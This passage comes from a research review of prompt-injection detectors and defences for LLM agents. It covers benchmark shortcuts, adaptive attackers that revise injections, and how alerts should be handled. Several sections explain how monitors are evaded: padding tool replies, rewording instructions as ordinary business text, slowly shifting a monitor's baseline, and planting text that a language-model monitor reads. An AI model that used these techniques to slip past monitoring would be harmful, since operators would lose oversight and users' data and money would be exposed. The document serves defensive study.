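| Hard negatives only | 38.7% | 0.039 |

Precision therefore changes threefold even though the detector, the threshold and the attack rate stay the same. This detector reads no text, so it must be responding to which tools appear in the hard negatives, how the agent uses them or how long the replies are, rather than to alarming words. Detectors that do look for alarming words could do even worse, since Pinjari and Saint-Germain found at least one of 26 suspicious terms in 97% of the hard negatives but only 71% of the attacked traces.

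A fingerprint can fail in a similar way if the harmless runs used to test it are too uniform. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a detector that compared a model's responses with a statistical baseline. The paper reports an AUROC of 0.82 on held-out data, but the detector flagged 92% of harmless responses once the inputs became realistically varied. Comparing each response only with earlier responses to the same test prompt cut this to 30%, and the detector still caught every strong attack. Even with that improvement, at a 2% attack rate, at most 6.4% of alerts would be real attacks.

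### When the agent has new tools

As agents change, a detector will encounter tools that were not in its training data. Abbasi and colleagues define tool coverage as the share of tool calls in the test that use a tool found in the harmless training traces. They lowered coverage in steps by hiding the names of randomly chosen tools at test time, leaving the traces otherwise unchanged.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False-positive rate, all known | False-positive rate, none known |
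|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Behaviour and tools | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| Call sequence | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |

The ranking reverses completely, with the detector that was best with familiar tools becoming the worst and the simplest one, which ignores tool names, becoming the best. The reversal happens somewhere between 78% and 48% coverage, so the more complex detectors lose their advantage by the time about half of an agent's tools are new.

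The cause is an input that never occurred in training. The detector that combines behaviour and tools computes

score = w_A · z_A + w_B · z_B + b

where z_A holds the tool counts, z_B the measures of behaviour, and w_A, w_B and b are learned. If a trace contains no known tool, every tool count is zero, so the first term is the same for all such traces. It can no longer help to rank them, and the behaviour weights rank them badly on their own because training fitted them to work together with the tool counts.

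The constant term also pushes every score towards "hijacked". It is between 1.65 and 1.90, which multiplies the odds of a hijacking by five to seven compared with a trace whose tool counts are average. This would raise a 10% probability to around 40%, which explains why recall and false alarms rise together.

The call-sequence detector has a special input for unknown tools, but no training trace contained one, so the detector never learned a useful value for that input. Abbasi and colleagues fixed this with dropout, replacing each tool name in the training data with "unknown" 20% of the time. With no known tools, the AUROC rose from 0.674 to 0.794, and the false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7% at every level of coverage. Performance with familiar tools did not drop (0.943, compared with 0.936 before). A similar change to the detector that combines behaviour and tools brought it roughly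 level with the behaviour-only one.

A harder test left one of AgentDrift's five domains, along with all its tools, out of the training data. The call-sequence detector's AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.74. A detector rebuilt to DriftNet's design scored 0.90 to 0.96, because it reads a tool's name as text and can place a new name near similar ones.

Even when a detector ranks traces well, its old threshold may fail on a new kind of task. The rebuilt detector flagged 0.1% of harmless traces in familiar domains but 10.6% in the web domain. It caught about 80% of hijackings in familiar domains but only 34.5% in banking.

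AgentDrift makes the problem look worse than it is because its five domains share no tools. When Abbasi and colleagues held out whole task suites from AgentDojo instead, the reversal between the two logistic regressions did not appear consistently.

### How random splits inflate scores

Researchers usually divide their data at random into training and test sets. If several traces show agents doing the same task, some will end up in each set, and a detector can score well on the test by recognising the task.

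*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measured this on RAS-Eval, which has 80 tasks, 605 benign sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. One set of features described each call without its content, using the tool's name, a number computed from the arguments and the length of the reply. The other represented the meaning of the arguments and replies. Zavrak trained the same kind of neural network on each, first with a random split and then with a split that put no task in both the training and test sets.

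| Features | AUROC, random split | AUROC, separate tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Without content | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| With content | 0.992 | 0.891 |

The detector without content lost most of its apparent ability, because different tasks use different tools and it had learned which tools went with which tasks. In AgentDrift, however, all tasks in a domain share the same tools, and separating the tasks made no measurable difference to the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested. A split by task is therefore a good precaution, but it tests a detector on new tools only if the tools differ between tasks.

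Zavrak's best detector, which combines many decision trees, reached an AUROC of 0.975 even when the training and test tasks were separate. Its recall was 92.7% and its false-positive rate was 7.1%. At a 2% attack rate, that would give a precision of about 0.21, so roughly four in five alerts would be false. Separating the tasks corrects the estimate of how well a detector generalises, but it doesn't prevent false alerts from outnumbering true ones when attacks are rare.

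Zavrak also found that recall depended heavily on how much an attack altered. In one run, a neural network caught 87% of the attacks that altered both the arguments and the replies, but only 37% of the 57 attacks that altered just the arguments, as a redirected payment does.

### From one benchmark to another

In their hardest test, Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on AgentDrift and ran them on AgentDojo. They used recorded runs by five models, with 2,294 successful hijackings and 392 harmless runs. As a control, they trained the same kinds of detector on AgentDojo and tested them on user tasks left out of the training data.

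| Detector | AUROC, trained on AgentDrift | AUROC, trained on AgentDojo |
|---|---:|---:|
| Behaviour only | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Behaviour and tools | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Call sequence | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Rebuilt DriftNet | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Text classifier | 0.520 | 0.996 |

After training on AgentDrift, none of the detectors did better than guessing. The one that uses behaviour and tools flagged 22.4% of the harmless runs and 22.5% of the hijacked ones. The control shows that AgentDojo's hijackings are detectable in principle, so the problem is mainly what the detectors learned from AgentDrift. It doesn't show which difference between the benchmarks matters most. AgentDrift's traces are synthetic, while AgentDojo's come from real agent runs, and the benchmarks also differ in their tasks, attacks and definitions of a successful hijacking. Only 7.5% of AgentDojo's tool calls used a tool that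 appeared in the detectors' training data.

AlignmentCheck, which uses a language model to compare each action with the user's request, was trained on neither benchmark. It reached an AUROC of 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Although these scores are almost the same, the monitor flagged 17.3% of harmless AgentDojo runs with Llama and only 3.8% with Sonnet. At a 2% attack rate, its precision was 0.096 with Llama and 0.320 with Sonnet.

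So the choice of model matters a great deal, but even with the better model, two out of three alerts would be false. The estimate for Sonnet is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.203 to 0.591, because there were few harmless runs. On AgentDrift, Sonnet flagged more harmless traces than Llama did, which brought its precision down to 0.054. Meta had already evaluated the monitor's prompt on AgentDojo, so the results there may somewhat overstate the monitor's performance.

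In another 4,987 AgentDojo runs, the attacks failed. The monitor flagged 21.2% of these runs with Llama and 6.3% with Sonnet, while the text classifier trained on AgentDojo flagged 30.8%. These lower rates fit the monitor's design, since an agent that resists an attack has usually done nothing that conflicts with the user's request.

### What the detectors had learned instead

The text classifier scored almost perfectly on both benchmarks but failed to transfer between them, which suggests that it had learned how each benchmark was made. In AgentDrift's training data, the word "2026" appears in 74% of the benign traces and 85% of the resisted attacks, but in only 5% of the successful attacks and none of the hard negatives. The year has nothing to do with hijacking, so the model that generated the traces evidently followed a different template for each category.

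Pinjari and Saint-Germain recommend hiding these clues by replacing names, addresses and amounts with placeholders. Abbasi and colleagues tried anonymising names, masking details of the invented users and removing digits, and the text classifier's AUROC changed by at most 0.001. The clues are spread over so many words that removing the obvious ones has almost no effect. Pinjari and Saint-Germain also recommend keeping each invented user in only one part of the data, because a detector can often infer the answer from the user's identity. That precaution made no measurable difference to the detectors in the study either.

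AgentDojo has a simpler clue, five fixed phrases from its attacks. They appear in 99.6% of the hijacked runs, 94.7% of the runs where the attack failed, and none of the harmless runs. Searching for these phrases separates hijacked runs from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.998, without using any information about what the agent did.

Detectors that read no text relied on a different shortcut, the length of the tools' replies. In AgentDrift, attacked traces tend to have shorter replies, even in steps unrelated to the attack. This is probably another artifact of how the traces were generated. Removing the two reply-length features from the behaviour-only detector lowered its AUROC by 0.11 to 0.22 in every domain left out of training.

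An attacker who writes part of a reply also controls its length. Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to each reply that contained planted text, then reran the detectors.

| Detector | Recall, original replies | Recall, longer replies |
|---|---:|---:|
| Behaviour and tools | 77.1% | 3.3% |
| Call sequence | 68.2% | 0% |
| Rebuilt DriftNet | 79.6% | 53.1% |

They changed only the recorded traces, so they don't know whether agents would still have obeyed the longer text. On AgentDojo, hijacked runs have slightly longer replies than harmless ones, and the same change slightly raised the recall of the detector that uses behaviour and tools. Reply length points in opposite directions on the two benchmarks, so it is unlikely to reveal much about hijacking.

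### Which remedies help?

Reporting precision at a realistic attack rate takes little extra work. *Confidently Wrong* points out that miss rates and false-positive rates at a fixed threshold don't depend on how common attacks are, so a researcher can measure them once on any mixture and put the expected attack rate into the formula. Abbasi and colleagues had previously discarded hijacked traces until only 2% remained, which made the uncertainty about one detector's ranking score 2.5 times as large as when they kept every trace and adjusted the weights. They also recommend stating the mix of harmless cases beside every precision figure, and the results on hard negatives show why.

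A related remedy is to compare detectors by their recall at a low false-positive rate. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calls this a key measure because an operator can tolerate stopping or escalating only a small share of harmless traffic. Researchers often choose a false-positive rate of 1%. A detector with 80% recall at that rate has a precision of 62% if 2% of sessions are attacked, but only 7% if 0.1% are. Rarer attacks require a lower rate, which takes a lot of harmless data to verify. If a detector raises no false alarms on n harmless sessions, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm.

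Those sessions should come from the agent that the detector will protect, because results carry over only partly from one agent to another. Liu compared the fifteen scanners' rankings across benchmarks using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Between AgentDojo and τ-bench, Kendall's τ was 0.67 for false-positive rates but 0.28 for recall. Between BIPIA and AgentDojo, it was 0.01 for recall.

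Testing on a dataset left out of training exposes shortcuts but doesn't remove them. *When Benchmarks Lie* tried seven standard methods for making a probe less dependent on its training datasets. The best improved accuracy on unseen datasets by 0.7 percentage points, and the worst reduced it by 1.75. The paper also found that a classifier using the model's internal features could identify which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Some of the information that identifies the dataset also identifies attacks, which may be why removing it can lower accuracy.

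Operators can also reset the threshold for a new setting, which can limit the number of alerts but doesn't improve how the detector ranks traces. Abbasi and colleagues used 200 unlabelled traces from each new domain to choose a threshold that would return alerts to their old level. For the detector that uses behaviour and tools, this cut the average false-positive rate from at least 50% to between 22% and 31%. But when they assumed that only 2% of those traces were hijacked, the call-sequence detector's recall fell to between 12% and 27%.

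Adding hard negatives to the training data had the most uneven results. Shire and Kim added 419 harmless prompts about security topics, written or selected to resemble attacks. One classifier's false-positive rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on similar prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on harmless security-related prompts from public collections. Increasing the number of added prompts from 100 to 419 made no consistent difference. Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem either, because the classifier gave many of the harmless prompts scores close to 1. Shire and Kim did not test whether training on prompts from the public collections would work better.

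## How do these detectors fail against an attacker who adapts?

Rare attacks and unfamiliar tools can defeat a detector even when nobody is trying to evade it. An adaptive attacker tries to evade it by revising the attack in response to the agent or its defences. Most of the scores reported so far come from tests without such an attacker, in which researchers counted how many attacks from a fixed list the detector caught.

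### Why a fixed list says little

An attacker who can retry needs only one attempt that the detector misses. Suppose a detector has a recall of 95%, and each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting past it. The chance that at least one of n attempts gets past is

P(at least one miss) = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 34% for 8 attempts and 96% for 64, even if the attacker learns nothing from the failures. A real attacker can also study which versions came close. They can practice without alerting the victim, because anyone can subscribe to a commercial agent and try attacks on their own account.

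*Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley) describes a setting in Anthropic's coding agent that resisted every attack in 72 fixed scenarios, but a researcher's attack from outside that set worked in three of five runs. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to twelve published defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

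### Are the benchmarks too weak?

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, argue that the standard benchmarks are too easy to tell good defences from bad ones. Their evidence comes from testing a simple "firewall" called the Sanitizer, a language model that reads the user's request and each tool reply, then rewrites the reply to remove anything that looks like an injection. It needs no training. With GPT-4o as the agent, it cut attack success on AgentDojo from 57.7% to 0%. It also stopped every attack they added to τ-bench.

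On Agent Security Bench, 16% of attacks still succeeded, but Bhagwatkar and colleagues found a fault in the benchmark. The benchmark adds the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even when the agent did not choose them, then counts any use of those tools as a successful attack. When they let an undefended agent choose its own tools, attack success fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. Dang tested Praetor on this benchmark, so some of the attacks Praetor appeared to stop may have succeeded without it only because of the benchmark's design.

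Some of AgentDojo's planted texts overwrite information the agent needs, such as the items and amounts in a bill, so the agent fails the user's task even if it ignores the attack. After Bhagwatkar and colleagues corrected this and some overly strict checks, an undefended agent completed 72% of user tasks under attack, up from 61%.

A harder test built from AgentDojo's Slack tasks has three stages. The first uses an existing attack. If that fails, the second tries seven templates that disguise the instruction as harmless supporting information. If those fail too, the third uses a language model, given details of how the defence works, to revise the attack over ten rounds. The test compares the Sanitizer with PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find injections and then deletes them.

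| Defence | Success with existing attack | Added by disguised instructions | Added by adaptive attacker | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 64.0% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| Sanitizer | 0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30.0% |

PromptArmor had mostly failed before the attacker began to adapt, so even a better fixed list of attacks would have exposed its weakness. The Sanitizer's weakness showed mainly once the attacker adapted. Bhagwatkar and colleagues designed both the Sanitizer and the attacks, so the Sanitizer's lead over PromptArmor is less certain than the finding that both defences did much worse than their benchmark scores suggested.

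### What revision does to an agent

BrowseSafe-Adapt, part of the *BrowseSafe++* project, measures how much an attacker gains by revising injections found on real websites. It runs an agent in a sandbox with a user's task, an attacked page and invented private data. A checker with fixed criteria tests whether the agent has achieved the attacker's goal. If not, one language model analyzes why the attack failed and another rewrites the injection. The sandbox then resets for the next attempt, with a maximum of 64 attempts.

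Chen and colleagues ran this on 1,024 tasks with seven agents. The last two columns split the results after revision by whether the attacker wanted only to influence the agent's answer or to change something such as a file or message.

| Agent | Original injection | After revision | Answer only | Changes something |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
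| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 98.0% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

These figures measure how well the agents resist injections. No detector screened the pages, so the table says nothing about a detector's recall.

Retrying alone does not explain the increase. If every attempt on Flash-Lite had an independent 4% chance of success, attacks would succeed on about 28% of tasks within 8 attempts, but the revised attacks succeeded on 79%. The original success rates are also weak predictors of how well an agent will resist revised attacks. Sonnet 5 followed the original injections about four times as often as GPT-5.5, yet it resisted the revised ones much better.

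The attacker in this test is strong because it can review the agent's whole run after each failure. Someone who plants text on a website would not normally see that much of a victim's session, but could get similar information by running the same agent privately.

### The same attacker against a screened agent

Chen and colleagues also repeated the test on Flash-Lite with BrowseSafe-Guard checking each page in Markdown before the agent read it. When the detector flagged a page, the agent received a notice that the page was blocked, then continued the task.

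| | No detector | BrowseSafe-Guard |
|---|---:|---:|
| Success of original injections | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Success within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Success within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Average attempts per task | 9.7 | 17.0 |
| User tasks completed without an attack | 97.9% | 91.2% |

BrowseSafe-Guard blocked 94.5% of the pages with original injections, but after the attacker revised the injections, attacks got past it and succeeded on 82.8% of the tasks. The attacker still needed about three quarters more attempts on average with the detector in place (counting each task where every attempt failed as 64), and success at changing something fell from 82% to 67%. The extra attempts matter most if the attacker has to make them against the real target, where each blocked page can warn the operator. Chen and colleagues had trained the detector on fixed injections, so the result does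 not show how well it would do after training on revised ones.

In 14 cases, the attack achieved its goal even though the detector blocked the page. Some of these attackers wanted to disrupt the user's task, which blocking the page can do. Among attacks that changed something, the agent also completed the user's task in 182 of the 194 successes, so a user who checked only whether the task was done would have missed those attacks.

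### Content with no command to find

Many detectors look for text that tells the agent to do something. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a malicious text contains no such instruction. Two people checked each of 991 texts from five attacks on web agents and found an explicit instruction in 601 of them. The other 390 were either page elements meant to collect personal details or captions that a model had written for images altered by an attacker.

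The benchmark covers six text detectors and six image detectors. The table gives the recall of three text detectors and of a combination of five text detectors that raises an alert if any one of them does.

| Malicious text | PromptArmor | DataSentinel | PromptGuard 2 | Any of five |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Page element, explicit instruction | 91.9% | 98.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Page element, no explicit instruction | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
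| Image caption, explicit instruction | 40.4% | 9.6% | 12.8% | 40.4% |
| Image caption, no explicit instruction | 0% | 0% | 8.3% | 8.3% |

Detectors almost always catch attacks in page elements that include an explicit instruction, but never catch the same attacks once the instruction is removed. Text detectors also miss explicit instructions in pop-ups. They caught at most about 1% of the malicious ones because other text obscured the instruction.

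Liu and colleagues then rewrote 84 malicious forum comments by hand, removing the explicit instructions but keeping the attackers' aims. PromptArmor's recall fell from 70% to 36%. Their main results put its recall on the original comments at 61%, which would make the drop smaller but still large. This was a weak attack, since they did not optimise the comments against any detector. The benchmark also measures only detection, not how often an agent would have followed the rewritten comments.

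Retraining a detector on a new attack helps it catch that attack. A simple classifier that had caught none of the forum comments caught 90% of them after training on examples, but it still caught none of the other attacks. An operator who retrains after each incident may therefore miss each new kind of attack when it first appears.

### Harm that depends on the context

According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, in which an attacker wins someone's cooperation with a plausible story. An email asking for the quarterly figures may be identical whether it comes from the company's auditor or from a thief. The email doesn't show whether the company uses that auditor, so a detector that reads only the email can't distinguish the two. A detector with access to the user's contacts has a better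 chance, but a new, legitimate auditor would look as unfamiliar as the thief.

An adaptive attacker is likely to end up with this kind of text even without planning to. If a scanner blocks every version that sounds like an order, the surviving versions will sound like normal business. Lowering the scanner's threshold to catch them would also block more of the user's real correspondence.

### Gradual corruption of a profile

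If the operator keeps updating a fingerprint from live use, an attacker can gradually shift its baseline. No experiment covered here measures how well this works, but the mail agent illustrates the risk. Its summaries average 150 words with a standard deviation of 20, and any summary above 210 words raises an alert. If planted text raises the average to 170 words, few summaries will exceed that limit. When the operator rebuilds the profile from those runs, the limit rises to 230, assuming the standard deviation stays the same. A second round averaging 190 words raises it to 250, so a 230-word summary that would originally have raised an alert now passes.

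The attacker would have to influence most of the agent's runs for a long time, which is much harder than planting one line in a bill. This is more plausible for an attacker who controls a source the agent reads every day, such as a newsletter or a shared spreadsheet.

*Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes that a monitor should never change its own baseline in response to what it observes. A separate process would propose, authorise and activate each change, and keep the old versions. Particularly important changes might need approval from several people. With this record, an operator could compare the current limit of 250 words with the original 210 and ask why it changed. But Brömme points out that a system can correctly record and store a malicious rule, so the protection depends on the people who approve the changes. The proposal is conceptual and includes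 no measurements. Another drawback is that a profile that changes slowly goes out of date.

### When the monitor reads the attacker's text

A monitor that is itself a language model may classify hostile text as harmless, as PromptArmor did with the disguised instructions. It may also follow instructions in the text, for instance by giving the verdict the attacker asks for. Known-answer detection is exposed to this second failure because the secret key and the hostile text share a context. The Sanitizer has an additional risk because the agent reads its output. An injection that controlled the Sanitizer could put the attacker's instruction in that output.

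Brömme describes two ways hostile text can reach the monitor. The monitor may read an outside document during normal checking, or a hijacked agent may write a file containing instructions for the monitor. In the second case, the agent may have had permission to write the file and followed every expected step, so a check on its actions would find nothing wrong. A one-way connection, which lets the monitor observe the agent but prevents the agent from changing the monitor's settings, does not help because the hostile text is in what the monitor observes.

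Brömme therefore recommends isolating any language model that interprets such content. The model should have no control over the monitor's rules, passwords, stored evidence or enforcement, and other components should treat its verdict as one piece of evidence. This limits what an attacker gains by taking over the model, but the verdict can still be wrong, so a system that allows every action the model labels "safe" would remain vulnerable.

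### Training against an opponent who adapts

One response is to train the detector against a simulated adaptive attacker, as DataSentinel does. That attacker knows the secret key, but its attacks always contain a competing instruction. In *WAInjectBench*, DataSentinel caught nearly all the page elements with explicit instructions but none of the texts without them. It also missed all 84 forum comments, even though they contained instructions. The training seems to protect against attacks similar to the simulated ones and much less against others.

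OpenAI tests its Atlas browser agent against a more persistent opponent. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks* describes language models trained through reinforcement learning to find injections that work over long tasks. When they find a new kind of attack, OpenAI trains the agent to resist it and uses records of the attack to improve its monitoring. OpenAI can discover weaknesses this way before someone else does, but only those that the automated opponent finds.

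### A probe that resisted its attacker

PIShield, the probe that reads a model's activations for signs of an instruction, has the best reported result against an attacker with full access. Zou and colleagues gave the attacker the weights of both the application's model and the detection model, as well as PIShield's classifier. The attacker revised the injected instruction to minimise

loss = −log(1 − P(injection)) + λ · ℓ(output, attacker's desired output)

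The first term is small when PIShield classifies the text as clean, and the second is small when the application does what the attacker wants. The weight λ was 1. After 100 steps of optimisation on 100 examples from each of four datasets, PIShield missed 2% of the attacks on one dataset and none on the other three.

Zou and colleagues suggest that the attacker's two aims conflict, because changes that make a model more likely to obey an instruction also make the instruction easier to recognise in the model's activations. This is a plausible reason for optimism about detecting attacks that depend on an instruction. It would not apply to the page elements and captions that contain no instruction, and the test did not include any of these. The datasets also consisted of short texts with no agents, and the attacker used one search method with default settings. A person or a language model that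 rewrote the whole text might find weaknesses that this search could not.

### Keeping the attacker's text away from the detector

AlignmentCheck never receives the tool replies, so an instruction planted in one cannot reach it directly, and Praetor has no language model for an attacker to manipulate. These are advantages over a scanner that has to read everything the attacker writes.

The attacker still influences what such detectors receive, through the agent's reasoning, the arguments of its tool calls or the length of the tool replies. An attacker can also choose a goal that looks like part of the user's task, as with the website visits that got past AttriGuard.

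The published tests of AlignmentCheck and Praetor used weaker attackers than BrowseSafe-Adapt. Meta tested AlignmentCheck by replaying recordings of one family of fixed attacks, and Dang tested Praetor by replacing words in malicious arguments with synonyms. Neither test had an attacker who observed the detector's decisions and tried again, so we don't yet know how well this separation protects against a persistent attacker.

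### Combining independent signals

An operator can also run several detectors and raise an alert if any of them does. For two detectors with miss rates m₁ and m₂ and false-positive rates F₁ and F₂, if their errors are independent,

combined miss rate = m₁ × m₂

combined false-positive rate = 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)

If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. If each flags 2% of harmless cases, the pair flags about 4%, which would be a good trade. But an adaptive attacker looks for attacks that both detectors miss, so the share that gets past both could be higher than 1%.

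*Beyond Pattern Matching* argues for combining signals that work in very different ways, so that an attacker has to satisfy several unrelated conditions at once. In a small test, attacks aimed at a detector of changes in writing style cut its detection rate from 100% to 0%. The full set of detectors still caught all 20 of the same inputs, and caught 14 of them without its trained classifier. The tool's developer ran this test, and the attacks targeted only one detector, whereas someone who knew about the full set would target all of it. The test therefore shows that the other detectors can catch attacks that one misses, but not that the full set resists an attacker who adapts to it.

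*WAInjectBench* found less benefit from combining detectors that read the same text. Averaged over all its attacks, the best single text detector, PromptArmor, had a recall of 27.7% and a false-positive rate of 0.11%. Combining all five text detectors raised recall to only 30.8% and the false-positive rate to 1.7%, because the detectors mostly missed the same attacks but raised false alarms on different harmless texts. If 2% of texts were malicious, using the combination instead of PromptArmor alone would lower precision from about 84% to 27%. Requiring a majority of the five to agree removed the false alarms but cut recall to 5.9%.

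The false alarms also add up over a page. Liu and colleagues estimate that with a false-positive rate of 2.5% per comment, the combination would flag 15.5% of harmless forum pages that have an average of 6.7 comments.

The text detectors almost always missed malicious pop-ups, but these changed how the page looked, and GPT-4o recognised 75% of them from screenshots while flagging only 0.3% of clean screenshots. But it caught none of the screenshots that an attacker had altered with pixel changes too small for a person to see, and even the combination of image detectors caught only 13% of those.

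In an agent Anthropic has deployed, a probe checks what tools return, and a separate classifier decides whether to allow the agent's next call. An injection that gets past the probe succeeds only if the classifier also accepts the resulting action. Willison, a software developer, notes that the classifier fails to stop 11% of dangerous actions.

A detector can also treat repeated attempts as evidence. *Beyond Pattern Matching* describes a tracker that becomes stricter towards a source after a series of inputs that score just below the alert threshold. In one test, ten such inputs caused it to block a later input that would otherwise have passed. An attacker cannot learn the tracker's current state from its published code. But the tracker has to link the attempts to one source, and it cannot detect attempts that the attacker makes on a private copy of the agent.

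## What should an operator do with an alert?

When attacks are rare, most alerts are false, so an operator needs a response that does little harm if the alert is false. The operator can block the content, remove the suspect passage, ask the user, stop the agent's next action, or log the session for review.

| Response | What it does in a real attack | What it costs when the alert is false |
|---|---|---|
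| Block the content | Keeps the agent from reading any of it | The agent loses a page or file it may need |
| Remove the passage | Lets the agent use the rest | Harmless text disappears, perhaps the one figure that mattered |
| Ask the user | Prevents harm if the user spots the problem | An interruption, and less attention for the next question |
| Stop the action | Prevents that action | An unfinished task |
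| Log the session | Helps to find and repair the damage | A reviewer's time |

The harm from blocking flagged content depends on the task. An agent comparing ten news articles can manage with nine, but an agent told to pay a bill can't do so if the bill is blocked. Attackers can also exploit blocking. For example, a seller could get a rival's product left out of a shopping agent's comparison by posting a review on the rival's page that sets off the scanner.

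Stopping an action partway through a task can be worse than never starting the task. If a false alert stops a travel agent after it cancels the old flight but before it books the new one, the user has no flight.

Logging an alert doesn't interrupt the user, and labels like DriftNet's can show a reviewer which steps to undo. But logging doesn't prevent any action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the action goes ahead, from an effective gate, which changes what can run. If an operator only logs alerts on bank transfers, the review is advisory, and a flagged transfer can still go through.

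### Finding the passage to remove

Removing only the planted text would let the agent finish its work, but few defences are that precise. In their February 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues found that only 6 of 41 defences work on single passages or smaller units, while 8 reject the agent's entire input.

*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to find the planted text in a document that a detector has already flagged. Running the detector on each sentence works badly because half an instruction may look harmless on its own. Detectors such as DataSentinel also react to commands and tend to miss accompanying material, such as a fake review the attacker wants the model to quote.

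PromptLocate first splits each sentence into pieces wherever two neighbouring words have sufficiently different embeddings. It then looks for commands with a version of DataSentinel that Jia and colleagues retrained on fragments, using binary search to find the shortest opening stretch of the document that the detector flags. The detector flags that stretch only when its last piece is included, so PromptLocate marks that piece, sets it aside and repeats the search until the detector no longer flags the remaining text.

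To find the material that comes with a command, it examines the pieces that follow. A small language model, GPT-2, estimates how well the later text fits with and without them:

score = log P(later text | earlier text) − log P(later text | earlier text + suspect pieces)

Both probabilities also depend on the user's instruction. A positive score means the suspect pieces make the later text less likely, as a paragraph on an unrelated subject would. PromptLocate removes the shortest run of pieces that has a positive score and whose removal leaves text that passes the detector. If no run meets both conditions, it removes everything up to the next marked command or the end of the document.

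Testing pieces together is much more accurate than testing them one at a time. When the retrained detector checked single pieces, it missed 63% of those with planted text. In another test, an attacker split one instruction across three of a product's ten reviews. Checking each review separately missed 32% of the malicious reviews and flagged 44% of the honest ones, while PromptLocate's search, which tests pieces together, missed 2% and flagged 1%.

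Jia and colleagues also ran PromptLocate on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent.

| Tasks | Attack success before removal | Attack success after removal | User tasks completed, no attack | User tasks completed, under attack | User tasks completed, after removal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Banking | 65% | 0% | 81% | 80% | 81% |
| Travel | 54% | 6% | 65% | 37% | 63% |
| Slack | 92% | 5% | 90% | 62% | 71% |
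| Workspace | 23% | 6% | 68% | 30% | 63% |

On the Slack tasks, PromptLocate found only 73% of the planted words. Removing them disabled most attacks, but the leftover text still interfered with the user's tasks. Each search took about 11 seconds on an inexpensive graphics processor and 5.8 seconds on a fast one, which is tolerable because only flagged documents need to be searched.

PromptLocate also worked against eight attacks designed to mislead its individual steps. It is unlikely to locate text that misleads without giving an instruction, such as a false complaint added to a good review, and Jia and colleagues doubt that any method could.

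Every document in these tests contained an injection, so the results do not show what happens after a false alert. The procedure suggests that the document would lose useful text. PromptLocate keeps deleting until the detector passes the rest, so after a false alert it always removes at least one harmless piece and usually some of the text after it. In a legitimate electricity bill, that piece would probably be the line with the amount and the account number, because it reads most like a command.

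Jia and colleagues describe the choice as a dilemma. Discarding every flagged document is safe but leaves tasks undone, while using the repaired version carries a small risk that part of the attack remains.

### Security, usefulness and delay

Wang and colleagues reviewed 78 papers and concluded that no existing defence is at once trustworthy (both secure and explainable), useful and fast. Having people write rules and approve actions can make an agent trustworthy but slows it down. Isolating the agent's planning from outside text is secure and fast but rules out some tasks. Changes to the prompt, extra training and language-model checkers keep the agent fast and useful but offer no guarantee.

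Wang and colleagues built AgentPI, a set of 200 test cases in which the agent's next step legitimately depends on something it reads. In one, a user asks the agent to send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner, and an attacker adds a false "correction" to the record of the bill. The agent then sends the colleague the wrong amount. They judge that 34 of the 41 defences cannot support tasks of this kind.

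The test covered eight defences, with GPT-4o mini as the agent. Four change the text of the prompt, for instance by marking where outside data begins and ends. The other four act on tool calls. They include MELON, Task Shield, and Progent, which enforces rules about which calls the agent may make. The table gives each defence's cost as a percentage of the cost with no defence.

| Defence | Works on | Time | Input tokens | Output tokens |
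|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sandwich | Prompt | 105% | 107% | 102% |
| Delimiters | Prompt | 94% | 97% | 94% |
| Paraphrasing | Prompt | 97% | 101% | 108% |
| Instruction | Prompt | 95% | 103% | 97% |
| Tool Filter | Tool calls | 84% | 77% | 92% |
| Progent | Tool calls | 79% | 104% | 111% |
| MELON | Tool calls | 192% | 213% | 155% |
| Task Shield | Tool calls | 311% | 178% | 274% |

The prompt changes added almost no overhead and left the agent about as useful as before, but they barely reduced attack success. Progent and MELON stopped nearly all attacks that made the agent use a different tool. Progent appears fast only because it rejected many tasks early. With Progent, the agent completed fewer than 30% of its tasks.

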